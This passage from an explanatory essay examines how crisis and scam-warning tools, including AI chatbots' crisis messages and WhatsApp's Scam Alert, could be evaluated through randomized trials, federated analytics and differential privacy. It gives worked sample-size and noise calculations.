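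Ethics committees can also waive consent openly. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023, *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*) obtained a formal waiver to test web pages on Australians who searched Google for terms linked to suicide or distress. They needed it because nobody could have asked for these people's consent before they searched. Google's software was to assign everyone who clicked on an ad, with equal probability, to either a general page or one tailored to their estimated age. Google gave the researchers only totals.

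The tailored pages did no better than the general page. After searches that didn't mention suicide, such as "feeling so alone", 20.3% of visitors to the tailored pages and 23.9% of visitors to the general page did something the researchers counted as engagement, such as opening the list of support services or staying for more than two minutes.

The totals also suggest that something went wrong with the assignment. Onie and colleagues list about 2,840 clicks for the general page and 3,390 for the tailored ones. A fair coin tossed 6,230 times would almost never land that unevenly, so something besides chance probably influenced which page people saw or how Google counted them. The comparison is therefore less trustworthy than a randomized one should be. The check needs nothing but the size of each group, so even a maker that receives no other data about its users could carry it out. (Koko's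 groups and 113's both pass.)

Withholding a protection is harder to defend than adding an untested one. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that in 2021 TikTok began withholding a new safety feature from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to test whether the feature reduced the time people spent on the app. The feature changed the algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026). A 16-year-old in the group without the feature died by suicide. Two US senators demanded an explanation in August 2026, and New York's attorney general has since added the test to a lawsuit. TikTok says it regularly tests new features like this, and denies that the tests make the app less safe for users who keep the original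 version.

Koko and TikTok both assigned people at random without separately asking for consent, but Koko did so to learn whether its message helped. The maker of a local tool can avoid much of the dispute over consent by asking people at installation whether the tool may sometimes withhold or vary a message to learn what works. Many people will install it before they are in a crisis, so they can decide while they are calm.

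### The missing trials inside AI chatbots

Many people in a crisis now turn to an AI chatbot rather than a helpline. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* surveyed 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis.

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), 60% of respondents said they were always or often likely to reach out to a chatbot in a crisis, compared with 5.6% for a helpline. More than half had never tried a helpline. A survey of people who use AI will naturally favour AI, but they are also the people who see a chatbot's crisis messages.

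Suggesting a crisis line may not help chatbot users much. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, report that none of the adults in the research they discuss described using a crisis line after a chatbot suggested one, and that some found the suggestion distressing. They know of no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend, and they say that nobody has tested Koko's approach inside a chatbot. All four work for Crisis Text Line, which has an interest in referrals, but their complaint about the lack of evidence is fair. The chatbot companies hold the records of who taps on a helpline link, and outside researchers can't see them.

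As of late 2026, there appears to be no published randomized trial of a crisis message inside a general AI chatbot. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (October 2026) examines a mental-health chatbot that brings in human clinicians when it detects a risk of suicide, but it is an implementation study, not a randomized trial. Most participants who screened positive said they already had psychiatric care, so their being in treatment afterwards would not show that the chatbot led them to it.

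A *feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* randomized 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts to three groups, with some receiving a chat-based session. That averages about 17 people per group, enough to learn whether teenagers will accept such a session but too few to measure a modest benefit. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, reviewed the research on chatbots' responses and still called for studies of how those responses affect people.

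A chatbot company could run a version of Koko's trial fairly easily. Its software already determines when to show a crisis message, and could randomly choose between two versions. One version might ask what is stopping the user from seeking help, a question that Nepal and colleagues found chatbots almost never ask. Some chatbots now let users contact a hotline from within the conversation, so the company could count how many users in each group did. It could publish the size of each group and the number of contacts without releasing any conversation text.

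### Why none of these trials counted deaths

All of these outcomes are proxies. Nobody has run a trial of a crisis message that could show whether it prevents suicides, mainly because suicide is rare enough that an enormous number of people would have to take part. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly risk of suicide without the message and p₂ is the risk with it. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5% of trials in which the message has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning it would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five.

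Suppose a message prevents one suicide in five, which would be a large effect for a few sentences on a screen. At 14.2 suicides per 100,000 people a year, close to the recent US rate, p₁ is 0.000142 and p₂ is 0.0001136. The formula gives about 2.5 million people in each group, followed for a year. Among people with a yearly risk of 1%, about seventy times higher, it gives about 35,000 per group.

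In both cases the comparison group would have about 350 deaths and the other group about 280. A trial needs roughly that many deaths to distinguish a fall of a fifth from chance, so the rarer the deaths, the more people it needs. In Germany, where Spahn and colleagues put suicides at 9,000 to 10,000 a year, the two groups together would include about 7% of the population.

These figures are optimistic for a tool that has to detect a crisis first. If the tool reached one in ten of the people who would otherwise die, and saved a fifth of those, suicides in the whole group would fall by 2%, and the trial would need about 270 million people per group. Koko avoided this dilution by comparing only the users it had flagged. A local tool could do the same if it ran its detector in both groups and recorded when it would have shown a message, but showed the message in only one group.

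Recruiting people at high risk is slow, however. If Koko's flagged users had a 1% yearly risk of death, which is only a guess, about eight people in each group of its trial would have been expected to die within a year, and a one-fifth reduction would have meant one or two fewer deaths. At its 2017 flagging rate, Koko would have needed about five years to find 70,000 people. Researchers need fewer people if they also count non-fatal self-harm, as those in the US health systems did, but somebody then has to find out about the self-harm.

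TikTok's test had enough people to reveal a difference in suicides much smaller than a fifth. At the national rate, the 15 million users without the new feature would have about 2,100 suicides a year, and roughly nine times as many users had the feature. With that many deaths expected, one death in the group without the feature, however terrible, can't show what the feature would have prevented. To find out, TikTok would have had to match its users with death records, but its test measured time spent on the app.

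Anonymity is a real obstacle to such matching. Koko needed only a random string to assign its users, but to ask them a question hours later, it had to reach the same people again. It could do this because they used it through messaging apps or had set up notifications by text or email. 113 kept no such connection, so it could learn nothing once the page had closed. To count deaths, researchers usually have to match participants with a register that lists people by name, which neither service could have done.

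A local tool can ask its user the next day how things went, but if the user doesn't answer, the maker can't tell whether they died, ignored the question, or uninstalled the tool.

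## Counting what happens on devices without seeing the content

A device that runs a local tool can tally what the tool does. If a million phones each recorded how many warnings they showed and how their owners responded, the maker could learn a good deal from the totals without having to see any message or any single phone's tally. Measuring a tool's performance on users' devices and combining only the summaries is called federated evaluation. It is one use of federated analytics, which Google introduced in 2020. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes federated analytics as a way to study raw data on people's devices while giving product engineers only the combined results.

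WhatsApp's Scam Alert is a useful example because Meta has explained in unusual detail how it counts. The feature's general release began on 8 December 2026 in countries where English is widely spoken, according to *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### From one warning to a total

Suppose a stranger messages Ana to demand a fee for a parcel she never ordered. The model on her phone flags the message, and WhatsApp pauses the chat and shows her where the sender is writing from and whether she and the sender share any groups. She blocks and reports the sender, and her phone adds one to its count of warnings and one to its count of "block and report" choices.

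1. At a random time when the phone is idle, it asks WhatsApp which counts it wants. An anonymous credential shows that the request comes from a genuine copy of the app, but not whose copy it is.
2. The phone checks the privacy settings attached to each request, including the strength of the noise and the minimum group size. If they are weaker than the limits written into the app, the phone refuses.
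3. The phone turns its records into daily totals. Ana's are one warning and one block. They carry no device identifier and only a rough time.
4. The phone checks the code on the receiving server. The server's processor produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and the phone looks for that fingerprint in a public log kept by an outside company. If it finds no match, it sends nothing.
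5. The phone encrypts the totals so that only the sealed part of the server can read them, and sends them through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees Ana's IP address but can't read her totals. The server can read her totals but doesn't see her address.
6. The sealed server adds Ana's totals to everyone else's and discards hers. It withholds any result with too few contributors, adds noise to the others and passes them to WhatsApp.

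WhatsApp then knows roughly how many warnings phones showed that day and how many led to each response, but not that Ana saw one. The server limits how often it releases results, because anyone who saw many noisy versions of nearly the same total could average out the noise.

The noise protects people more than the minimum group size does. If the minimum is 1,000, a dishonest insider could submit 999 fake reports, all zeros, so that Ana's is the only real report in the group and the total is her count. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) point out that fake devices can defeat the minimum group size in a similar system at Google, but differential privacy still protects the one real person in the group.

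### How complete the totals are

Phones run out of battery, lose their connection or go unused, so some counts arrive late or never. In *Federated Analytics in Practice*, Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024) measured how much this affects the Meta system that Scam Alert's counting builds on. They collected network speed data from nearly 100 million Android phones and kept a central copy for comparison.

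About 85% of the data arrived within 16 hours, 90% within a day and more than 96% within four days. The results were so close to the central copy that moving well under 1% of the data points to a different category would have made the two match. Adding noise on the sealed server made almost no visible difference. When each phone added its own noise instead, the error rose to around 2%, which would still be tolerable for many purposes.

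Those results are for a common event on an enormous number of phones. A small company's crisis tool would be harder to measure this way. If 2,000 people used The Guardian and 1% of them saw a pause in a given week, only 20 people would have a pause to report, and a minimum group size of 50 would suppress the result. Viridia could combine several weeks of reports, but it would learn of problems later.

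The phones that fail to report may also differ from the rest. *Mayfly* (Bian, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that estimates transport emissions from the location histories of people who opted in. Google's starting approach reached only 49% of devices. Giving phones lighter work and assigning it more efficiently raised that to 93%. Bian and colleagues warn that demanding tasks leave out weaker and poorly connected phones. If the owners of those phones receive more scams, or trust scammers more readily, the totals will be biased. Scam Alert's totals have a further bias because they cover only people who chose to turn it on, who may already be wary of strangers.

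### Three ways to hide one phone's count

Somebody or something has to add up the counts, and systems differ in how they stop it from learning what each phone sent.

Scam Alert relies on sealed hardware. The software inside can read Ana's counts while merging them, so users have to trust the processor's manufacturer to keep everyone else out, as Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge. Users also have to trust the manufacturer not to secretly cooperate with the company that runs the service. The phone can confirm that the server runs the published code, but somebody still has to read that code and check that it does nothing it shouldn't. Cheu and colleagues say their own system, which uses similar hardware, doesn't yet protect against side channels, such as the length of encrypted messages.

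Google's newer method keeps each phone's count encrypted even inside the sealed hardware. Gascón and Raykova announced it in May 2026 for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device protections against unwanted content. In a simplified version, one phone adds a secret key of 37 to its count of 1 and sends 38. Another adds a key of 58 to its count of 0 and sends 58. The server adds the two messages and gets 96. If it then receives the sum of the keys, 95, it can subtract that to get the total count of 1, but it can't determine which phone reported it. The real encryption is far more complex, but its encrypted counts can also be added together, and so can its keys.

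The server still needs help to unlock the sum without getting any phone's own key. Small committees of users' phones hold pieces of information that unlock only the combined total, with noise already mixed in. Older protocols also made all the contributing phones stay online and wait for one another, which is hard for phones. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) removed the wait, so each contributing phone sends only one message. Willow still needs a committee to unlock the total, and *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that it also relies on the committee to verify that the server has added correctly.

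A SafetyCore user has to trust that the encryption is sound and that nobody can take over a whole committee, perhaps by using fake phones. If either assumption is wrong, an attacker would still have to get past the sealed hardware. This makes Google's design the stronger of the two in theory, though harder for an outsider to understand.

Prio needs no special hardware. It splits each value between two servers run by different organisations. Apple and Google used it for their COVID-19 exposure notifications, which warned people that they might have been near someone infected. The phones didn't report those warnings, so health authorities couldn't tell how many people had received one. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) explains how Prio let the authorities find out.

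Let x be 1 if a phone showed a warning and 0 if it didn't. The phone picks a random number r and sends r to one server and x − r to the other. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number p, so numbers wrap around to 0 after p − 1, like hours on a clock. Here are three phones with p = 97.

| | True answer | Sent to server A (r) | Sent to server B (x − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's phone | 1 | 40 | 58 |
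| Ben's phone | 0 | 85 | 12 |
| Carla's phone | 1 | 22 | 76 |
| Sum, modulo 97 | 2 | 50 | 49 |

For Ana, 1 − 40 is −39, which wraps around to 58. Server A receives only 40, a random number that would have been just as likely if her answer had been 0. Server B receives only 58, which was also equally likely for either answer. At the end, each server publishes its sum. The two sums, 50 and 49, add up to 99, which wraps around to 2, the correct number of warnings.

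Because the answers are split, a phone with faulty or malicious software could send shares of 50 instead of 0 or 1, and neither server would notice. Prio therefore makes each phone prove that its answers are in range, using the fact that x(x − 1) = 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The phone constructs a polynomial f that passes through all its answers and a polynomial g that passes through each answer minus one. It also sends shares of their product, h, and the servers fix h at zero wherever there is an answer. If every answer is 0 or 1, f × g equals h everywhere. If any answer is something else, f × g and h are different polynomials, which rarely agree at a randomly chosen point. The servers check one such point together. This reveals nothing about the answers, because they lie elsewhere on the curves and the phone has mixed in random values. The proof limits how much one phone can change the total,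 but it can't show that the phone's answers are true.

In the United States, the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, ran one server and the National Cancer Institute ran the other. A third organisation, MITRE, added up the two sums. Users had to trust that the operators of the two servers wouldn't share what they received, since together they could reconstruct every phone's report. (Each phone also flipped an occasional answer at random, which would have given a little protection even then.)

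This is probably the easiest arrangement to explain to a user, but awkward to run. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, says that a corrupted intermediate result looks like a valid one because both look like random numbers. To test the whole system, engineers from at least three organisations had to set up two phones, simulate an exposure between them and turn off the noise. A small maker would struggle to arrange that alone. In 2022 the nonprofit was building Divvi Up, a service to let other organisations use the same kind of counting.

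| System | What hides a single phone's count | What its users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scam Alert | Sealed hardware | The processor's manufacturer, and whoever inspects the published code |
| SafetyCore | Encryption, with sealed hardware as a second layer | Either the encryption and its committees, or the hardware |
| Exposure notifications | A split between two servers | That two organisations don't pool their data |

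All three also require trust in the software on the phone, because no method of adding up counts can stop an app from counting more than its maker admits. Meta has promised to let users see what their phones shared and to publish the relevant code, which should make undisclosed counting easier to catch.

A maker may also have to choose between protecting people better and including more of them in the total. Mayfly uses neither sealed hardware nor encrypted sums, which Bian and colleagues considered too demanding for weak phones. Instead, Google's administrators are supposed to be unable to look into the server's memory, and a second person has to approve any change to the system.

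### When a user trusts the scammer

Meta overstates what the counts can measure when it calls the warning counts "essential for measuring precision" and the response counts "essential for measuring false positive rate".

The false positive rate is the share of harmless chats that set off a warning, or 1 minus the specificity. To calculate it, Meta would need to know how many harmless chats the model had checked, which Scam Alert doesn't count. Meta might be able to work out precision from the responses if users could always tell a scam from an honest stranger, but it built Scam Alert because they can't.

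Suppose 800 of 1,000 warnings concern real scams, and 15% of the people facing a scammer (120 people) trust them anyway. Of the 200 people with a harmless chat, suppose 30% (60 people) block the sender, perhaps because the warning frightened them, and the other 140 press "trust". WhatsApp sees 260 presses of "trust" and concludes that the precision is 74%, when it is really 80%. The error is this small only because the 60 people who blocked a harmless sender partly offset the 120 who trusted a scammer. There would also be about 260 presses if the precision were 90% and 21% of the people facing a scammer trusted them, with the same 30% of people in harmless chats blocking the sender. WhatsApp can't work out the precision from the total alone because the total also depends on how many people trust scammers and how many block harmless senders, and both rates are unknown.

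The error grows as scams become more convincing. If scammers find a story that persuades half of their 800 targets to trust them, the count of "trust" rises to 540 and the apparent precision drops to 46%, although the model is as accurate as before. An engineer who believed that figure might make the model less sensitive to those messages. The people who trusted a scammer would also get no more warnings in that chat, because marking a chat as trusted permanently turns off Scam Alert for it.

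Meta can partly check for this by looking for scams among the messages that users volunteer from trusted chats. The response counts are more informative about whether people act on a warning. A rise in blocking after Meta rewrites the warning text would be useful to know about even if the precision remained uncertain. But some people would have blocked the sender without a warning, so a count of blocks does not measure the warning's effect.

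Crisis tools have no user response as clear as blocking someone. Viridia could collect totals of its "helpful" and "not helpful" marks in the same way. But many of the Koko users who said the app had misread them later reported using a crisis service, so a "not helpful" mark from someone in distress may not mean a false alarm.

### Scams that never produce a warning

Totals have the same blind spot as a single device's log of alerts: a phone that missed ten scams reports the same zero as a phone that received none. The number of warnings depends on several things at once:

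warnings = scams × sensitivity + harmless chats × (1 − specificity).

WhatsApp sees only the total number of warnings. If that total is 9,000 and none are false alarms, the model may have caught 90% of 10,000 scams or 10% of 90,000. If the total falls to 4,500 the next month, scammers may have given up or changed their wording. Meta says that the warning counts show whether the model "is triggering at the right rate", but nobody can know the right rate without knowing how many scams there were.

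Scam Alert's design causes some of the misses. It ignores messages from the user's contacts, so it gives no warning if a criminal takes over a friend's account and asks for money, which Notebookcheck says is the scam that works best. Meta also trained the model on conversations that users had reported as scams. Scams that victims never recognised are unlikely to be in that data, so the model may be worst at detecting the ones people find hardest to spot.

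Google's claim for SafetyCore has the same problem. Gascón and Raykova write that private totals let engineers measure the "true positive" rate of safety models. In statistics, that term means sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model catches, which can't be calculated from totals of alerts. The two may have meant the share or number of alerts that are correct, but measuring either would still require evidence from outside the model that an alert was right.

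Meta could compare two versions of the model by giving them to random groups of phones at the same time, so that both face much the same scams. If one version gives 20% more correct warnings, its sensitivity must be 20% higher. This shows which version is better, but not how good either is, since the figures could be 60% and 50% or 96% and 80%. Phones could also count how often users report a chat that had set off no warning. Each such report would probably be a missed scam, so the total would give a rough minimum for the number of misses. It would leave out people who never found out or were too embarrassed to report the scam. Crisis tools don't have even this count, because there is no button for reporting that a tool missed someone in despair.

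Labels can also come from security researchers, who can obtain every version of Scam Alert's model and run it on their own messages. Anyone with a good collection of recent scams could therefore estimate the model's sensitivity without data from WhatsApp users, although the result would depend on how closely the collection resembled the scams people receive.

Meta appears to have published no results of its own. Neither its technical account nor the launch-day reports by Pogorelec and Starks (2026), in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*, give a figure for precision, sensitivity, or even the number of warnings during the beta. Before the beta, Meta asked outside researchers to confirm that no message content left the phone and that the model looked only for scams. Those checks are reassuring about privacy, but they don't measure how well the model detects scams.

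For Android's scam protections, Google cites a YouGov survey. Android users were 20% more likely than iPhone users to describe their phone's protections as "very effective" or "extremely effective", and 58% more likely to report having received no scam texts. The survey doesn't measure how many scams the software detects. The difference in reported texts might come from better filtering, but it might equally come from who buys which phone or who notices a scam when it arrives.

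### A grader inside the sealed server

Counting alerts can't reveal what the detector missed, because nobody looks at the conversations it didn't flag. A model inside a sealed server could check them. Google already runs something similar for Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes and summarises recordings. The app's developers wanted to know what people use it for, such as notes to themselves or business meetings, and they couldn't learn that by counting taps.

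*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains the method. If a user has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, the phone may encrypt some transcripts and upload them with a list of permitted processing steps. A sealed key service releases the decryption keys only to software on that list. Inside another sealed environment, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, reads each transcript and assigns it a topic. The server counts the topics, adds noise and releases only the noisy totals. Google can change the question it puts to the model, but the server still releases only noisy totals.

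So far the model only sorts transcripts. Lagzdin and Ramage say the same system can run a model that rates the accuracy of Recorder's summaries, but they give no ratings. Grading of this kind would be more valuable for a safety tool than sorting. Phones could upload a random sample of conversations, flagged or not, and the sealed model could compare its own classifications with the detector's. The maker would get an estimate of the detector's sensitivity in real use without any person reading a conversation.

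The estimate would depend on the grader's accuracy. Suppose 100,000 posts include 1,000 true crises, and a detector has Koko's sensitivity of 64% and specificity of 98%. The grader finds every crisis but also wrongly flags 0.84% of the harmless posts, the same error rate as the model judge that reviewed conversations with the chatbot Ash. It would count about 1,830 crises, of which about 830 would be false. The detector would have flagged 640 of the real crises and about 17 of the false ones, so its measured sensitivity would be 36% instead of 64%.

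The maker could correct for this if it knew the grader's error rate, but measuring that would require someone to label a set of realistic conversations by hand. Errors that the two models share are harder to correct. If both fail to recognize a user's private code for self-harm, as Ash's classifier did, the grader won't count a miss and the detector will look better than it is.

A phone could run the second model itself and report only whether that model agreed with the detector, so the conversation would never leave the device. Cheu and colleagues point out that models small enough for a phone are less capable and can slow the phone down, which is why Google moved the work to a server.

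### Does this count as "not collecting"?

Google's 2020 announcement of federated analytics was titled *Federated Analytics: Collaborative Data Science without Data Collection*. Cheu and colleagues cite it as earlier work behind their system.

For Recorder, that description stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, because a complete, encrypted transcript leaves the phone and waits on a server until the sealed software processes it. The system restricts who can read the transcript and what they can learn from it. Those restrictions are valuable and much stronger than a promise in a privacy policy, but they apply to data that Google has collected. Google also intends uploads to become unreadable after a deadline, though Cheu and colleagues concede that outsiders can't verify that this happens on time.

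The noise may also protect less than it seems to. Lagzdin and Ramage describe Recorder's guarantee as applying to each user, but Cheu and colleagues, in the technical paper behind the same system, write that it applies to each upload separately. The two descriptions agree if each phone uploads only once per counting period. Someone whose phone uploaded ten transcripts separately in that period would have weaker protection than the published setting suggests.

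Scam Alert has a better claim to the phrase, since message text stays on the phone unless the user shares it. But Meta slightly overstates this when it says that not "even the fact a scam was detected" reaches its servers unless the user reports it. Ana's phone sent a count of one warning to a sealed server, so Meta's claim is true only if that server isn't one of Meta's, or if a count that nobody can read doesn't qualify as reaching it. Most users would probably be happy with the arrangement if Meta described it plainly, for example by saying that it receives approximate totals of warnings and responses, combined across users.

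Apple and Google asked people separately whether they wanted to take part in the counting and let them change their minds later. The maker of a crisis tool has even more reason to do the same. Someone willing to be counted in a national total of scam warnings may still refuse to let a conversation about suicide leave their phone, however well the server receiving it is protected.

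## Running an experiment with noisy, anonymous results

To measure a warning's effect from anonymous totals, the maker has to randomly choose which phones show the warning, then compare the groups' totals. The noise that hides each person's answer also makes this comparison less precise, and adding it in the wrong place can make the effect undetectable.

### What ε promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a published result. Let D be the data of everyone in an experiment, and D′ the same data with one person's answer changed. Let M be the procedure, including its random noise, that turns the data into a result. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

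Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Any result is at most e^ε times as likely with Ana's real answer as with a different one. This limit is about 1.1 times at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 times at ε = 1.

Imagine a snoop who knows everyone else's answers and thinks there is a 1% chance that Ana used a crisis line. A result published at ε = 1 can raise that to 2.7% at most. At ε = 4 the limit is 36%, and at ε = 8 it is 97%, which is hardly a limit at all. Sun and Reiter (2025), in *Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes*, write that the research literature suggests values of 1 or less for robust protection, although real systems often use more. Apple has used 2, 4 and 8 for collecting data on matters such as emoji suggestions, according to Waudby-Smith, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets*.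 Meta gives no value of ε in its technical account of Scam Alert, though it promises to show users the settings. (Scam Alert and many other systems also have a second setting, δ, which is a very small allowance for exceeding the limit.)

The promise covers only the effect of taking part. If an experiment showed that people who talk to chatbots at three in the morning are often in distress, an employer who knew when Ana used them could draw conclusions about her, whether or not her phone had contributed data.

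### A phone that picks its own group

In an ordinary online experiment, the company's server assigns each user to a group. This is risky for a tool that reads private messages, because a dishonest insider could create an "experiment" containing only one journalist and send that journalist's phone a model that looks for a source's name.

In Scam Alert's experiments, which Meta uses to test new versions of the model, the phone instead anonymously requests a list of the available versions, generates a random number and uses it to choose its own group. The server can't influence that choice. With two versions and equal groups, for example, an even number could mean the current model and an odd number the new one.

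Meta has to enter every version in a public log before any phone can use it. The phone also rejects an experiment whose groups are too small or whose settings have changed since publication. Meta can enlarge a group but never shrink it, so nobody can start with a million phones and narrow the group to one. The sealed server then produces a separate noisy total for each group.

The maker needs to know how many phones are in each group as well as how many warnings they showed, so a phone with nothing to report should still count toward its group's total. Otherwise the maker would compare only the phones on which something happened.

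### Lying at random

If users don't want to trust any server, each phone can add the noise itself. The simplest method is randomized response, which Stanley Warner devised in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions. As Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe Warner's version, people secretly flip a biased coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they answer "yes" or "no" at random, so a "yes" doesn't prove that their true answer is "yes".

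A phone can do the same by reporting the truth with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite otherwise. At ε = 1, p is 73%. A "yes" is then p/(1 − p) = e^ε times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, which is exactly the most that the definition allows.

The analyst knows how often phones lie and can correct for it. If π is the true share of people who would answer yes, the share of "yes" reports is

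q = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p),

which rearranges to

π = (q − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

Koko's two groups reported using a crisis service at rates of 48.9% and 39.8%. With randomized response at ε = 1, the expected shares of "yes" reports would be 49.5% and 45.3%. The random false answers shrink the difference between the groups from 9.1 points to 4.2. Dividing by 2p − 1, which is 0.46, recovers the original difference.

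The division also enlarges every chance error. The variance of the share estimated from n people is π(1 − π)/n without lies and q(1 − q)/(n(2p − 1)²) with them. The ratio of the second variance to the first is how many times as many people the experiment needs for the same accuracy.

| ε | Chance that a phone tells the truth | People needed, outcome near 44% | People needed, outcome of 1 in 1,000 |
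|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times as many | about 900 times as many |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 times | about 180 times |
| 4 | 98% | 1.1 times | 20 times |
| 8 | 99.97% | about the same | 1.3 times |

With the 652 people who answered Koko's follow-up, randomized response at ε = 1 would have given a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 26 percentage points, so Koko would have learned almost nothing about whether its message worked.

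Rare outcomes are much harder to measure because false reports far outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 people out of 100,000 have the outcome. At ε = 1, about 73 of their phones report it, and so do about 26,900 phones whose owners didn't have it. The number of false reports typically varies by about 140 by chance, so the 73 real ones can't be distinguished from that variation.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that at ε = 4 their private confidence intervals are nearly as narrow as intervals without privacy. But both kinds of interval allow for the greatest variation that any outcome could have. A rare outcome varies far less, so an experiment without privacy could measure it much more precisely, and privacy reduces precision more than their comparison suggests.

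Making the false answers more realistic can reduce the precision lost to privacy noise. The method in *Improving the Variance of Differentially Private Randomized Experiments through Clustering* (Javanmard, Mirrokni and Pouget-Abadie, 2025) sometimes replaces a person's answer with one drawn from a noisy summary of the answers in the same cluster, such as people in the same region. These replacements distort the results less than answers picked uniformly at random from all the possibilities. A central party must see the true answers first, so the method wouldn't suit users who trust no server.

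### One dose of noise for the whole group

The alternative is to add up the true answers and add noise once, to each group's total. Koga, Chaudhuri and Page (2023), in *Differentially Private Multi-Site Treatment Effect Estimation*, do this for randomized trials in hospitals. They draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. If N₁ and N₀ are the sizes of the groups and each answer counts as 0 or 1, then

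variance of the private estimate = ordinary variance + (2/ε²) × (1/N₁² + 1/N₀²).

Each person belongs to one group and can change only that group's total, so the two noisy totals together use ε of the privacy budget, not 2ε.

At ε = 1, the noise typically changes a group's total by 1.4 people. In a group of 1,000, this adds an error of about 0.14 percentage points. Ordinary sampling error is about 1.6 points for an outcome near 44%, so the noise added for privacy would barely affect the result.

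The table gives the typical error in a group's total, measured in people, at ε = 1.

| Group and outcome | Sampling error alone | Noise added once | Sampling and randomized response together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 44% | 16 | 1.4 | 34 |
| 100,000 people, 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.4 | 304 |

When every phone randomly alters its own data, the total error grows as more phones join. Noise added once, on the server, stays the same size however large the group is. This is also why Srinivas and colleagues found that noise added on individual phones distorted their network data, while noise added on the server hardly affected it. For a maker choosing a design, the decision about where to add noise matters far more than the decision about whether to add it.

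The amount of noise needed depends on how much one person could change the total. If a phone can report up to ten warnings instead of a single yes or no, the noise has to be ten times as large for the same ε. A maker should therefore have phones send the simplest answer that is sufficient for the experiment.

Sun and Reiter tested this kind of noise on a real trial that compared two daily doses of aspirin in 15,076 patients with heart disease. In the trial, 569 patients on the higher dose and 590 on the lower dose died or went to hospital with a heart attack or stroke. Without noise, the trial gives no evidence that the doses differ in effect.

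Sun and Reiter add noise to each group's count, work out which true counts could plausibly have produced the noisy ones, and check whether most of those would show a significant difference. If the answer is too uncertain, the method returns no conclusion. At ε = 0.2, 0.5 and 1, it gave the same result as an analysis of the original data. At ε = 0.06 it was inconclusive, which makes sense because noise of that strength typically changes each count by about 24 people, and the real difference was only 21. Adding a second noisy release with ε = 0.07, for a total of 0.13, was enough to reach a conclusion.

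The same amount of noise obscures more of the result in a smaller trial. In Sun and Reiter's simulations with 100 people and ε = 0.2, the noisy counts were usually compatible with almost any conclusion.

### Noise from many phones, seen by nobody

Chen, Cormode and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Experiment Design under Distributed Differential Privacy*, have every phone add a small share of the noise, so the total gets a single dose without anyone having to know its true value. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum, so each phone's report can be much closer to the truth than would be safe if the server could read reports individually.

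The method also works for outcomes on a scale, such as a rating from −1 to 1 of how someone feels.

1. The phone turns its outcome into a biased coin. An outcome of 0 gives a fair coin, a positive outcome makes heads more likely and a negative one makes tails more likely. The bias is smaller when users want more privacy.
2. The phone flips this coin a fixed number of times, such as 256, and sends the number of heads through secure aggregation.
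3. The server receives the total number of heads for each group. It subtracts the number that fair coins would have produced and rescales the rest to estimate the group's average.
4. The phones do the same with the square of each outcome. The average of the squares minus the square of the average is the variance, which shows how much people differ.
5. The server subtracts one group's average from the other's to get the treatment effect. It calculates a confidence interval wide enough to cover both sampling error and the noise.

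The averages and the variances have to share one privacy budget, which is the total ε that the maker allows. Chen and colleagues spend 99% of it on the averages. A poor estimate of the variance makes the interval slightly too wide or too narrow, but a poor estimate of the averages gives the wrong effect. (With yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, the squares are the same as the answers, so the maker needn't spend anything on them.)

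These are the average widths of the 90% confidence intervals in simulations with a true effect of 0.2 and the group sizes that Chen and colleagues give.

| People per group | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.779 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.084 |

At ε = 1, the smaller experiment loses some precision and the larger one almost none. At ε = 0.1, the smaller experiment is useless, because an interval centred on the true effect would run from about −0.2 to 0.6. Hiding the true totals from everyone lost almost no further precision, since the intervals were practically the same width when a trusted server added the noise.

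The noise did more damage when people hardly differed from one another. In another set of simulations with 1,000 people per group, the interval widened from 0.002 to 0.085 at ε = 1. The noise has to be large enough to hide someone at the very end of the scale, even if nobody is there. A maker who measures minutes spent talking to a counsellor would therefore do better to cap them at 60 than at 600, if few conversations last longer than an hour.

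### Looking before the end

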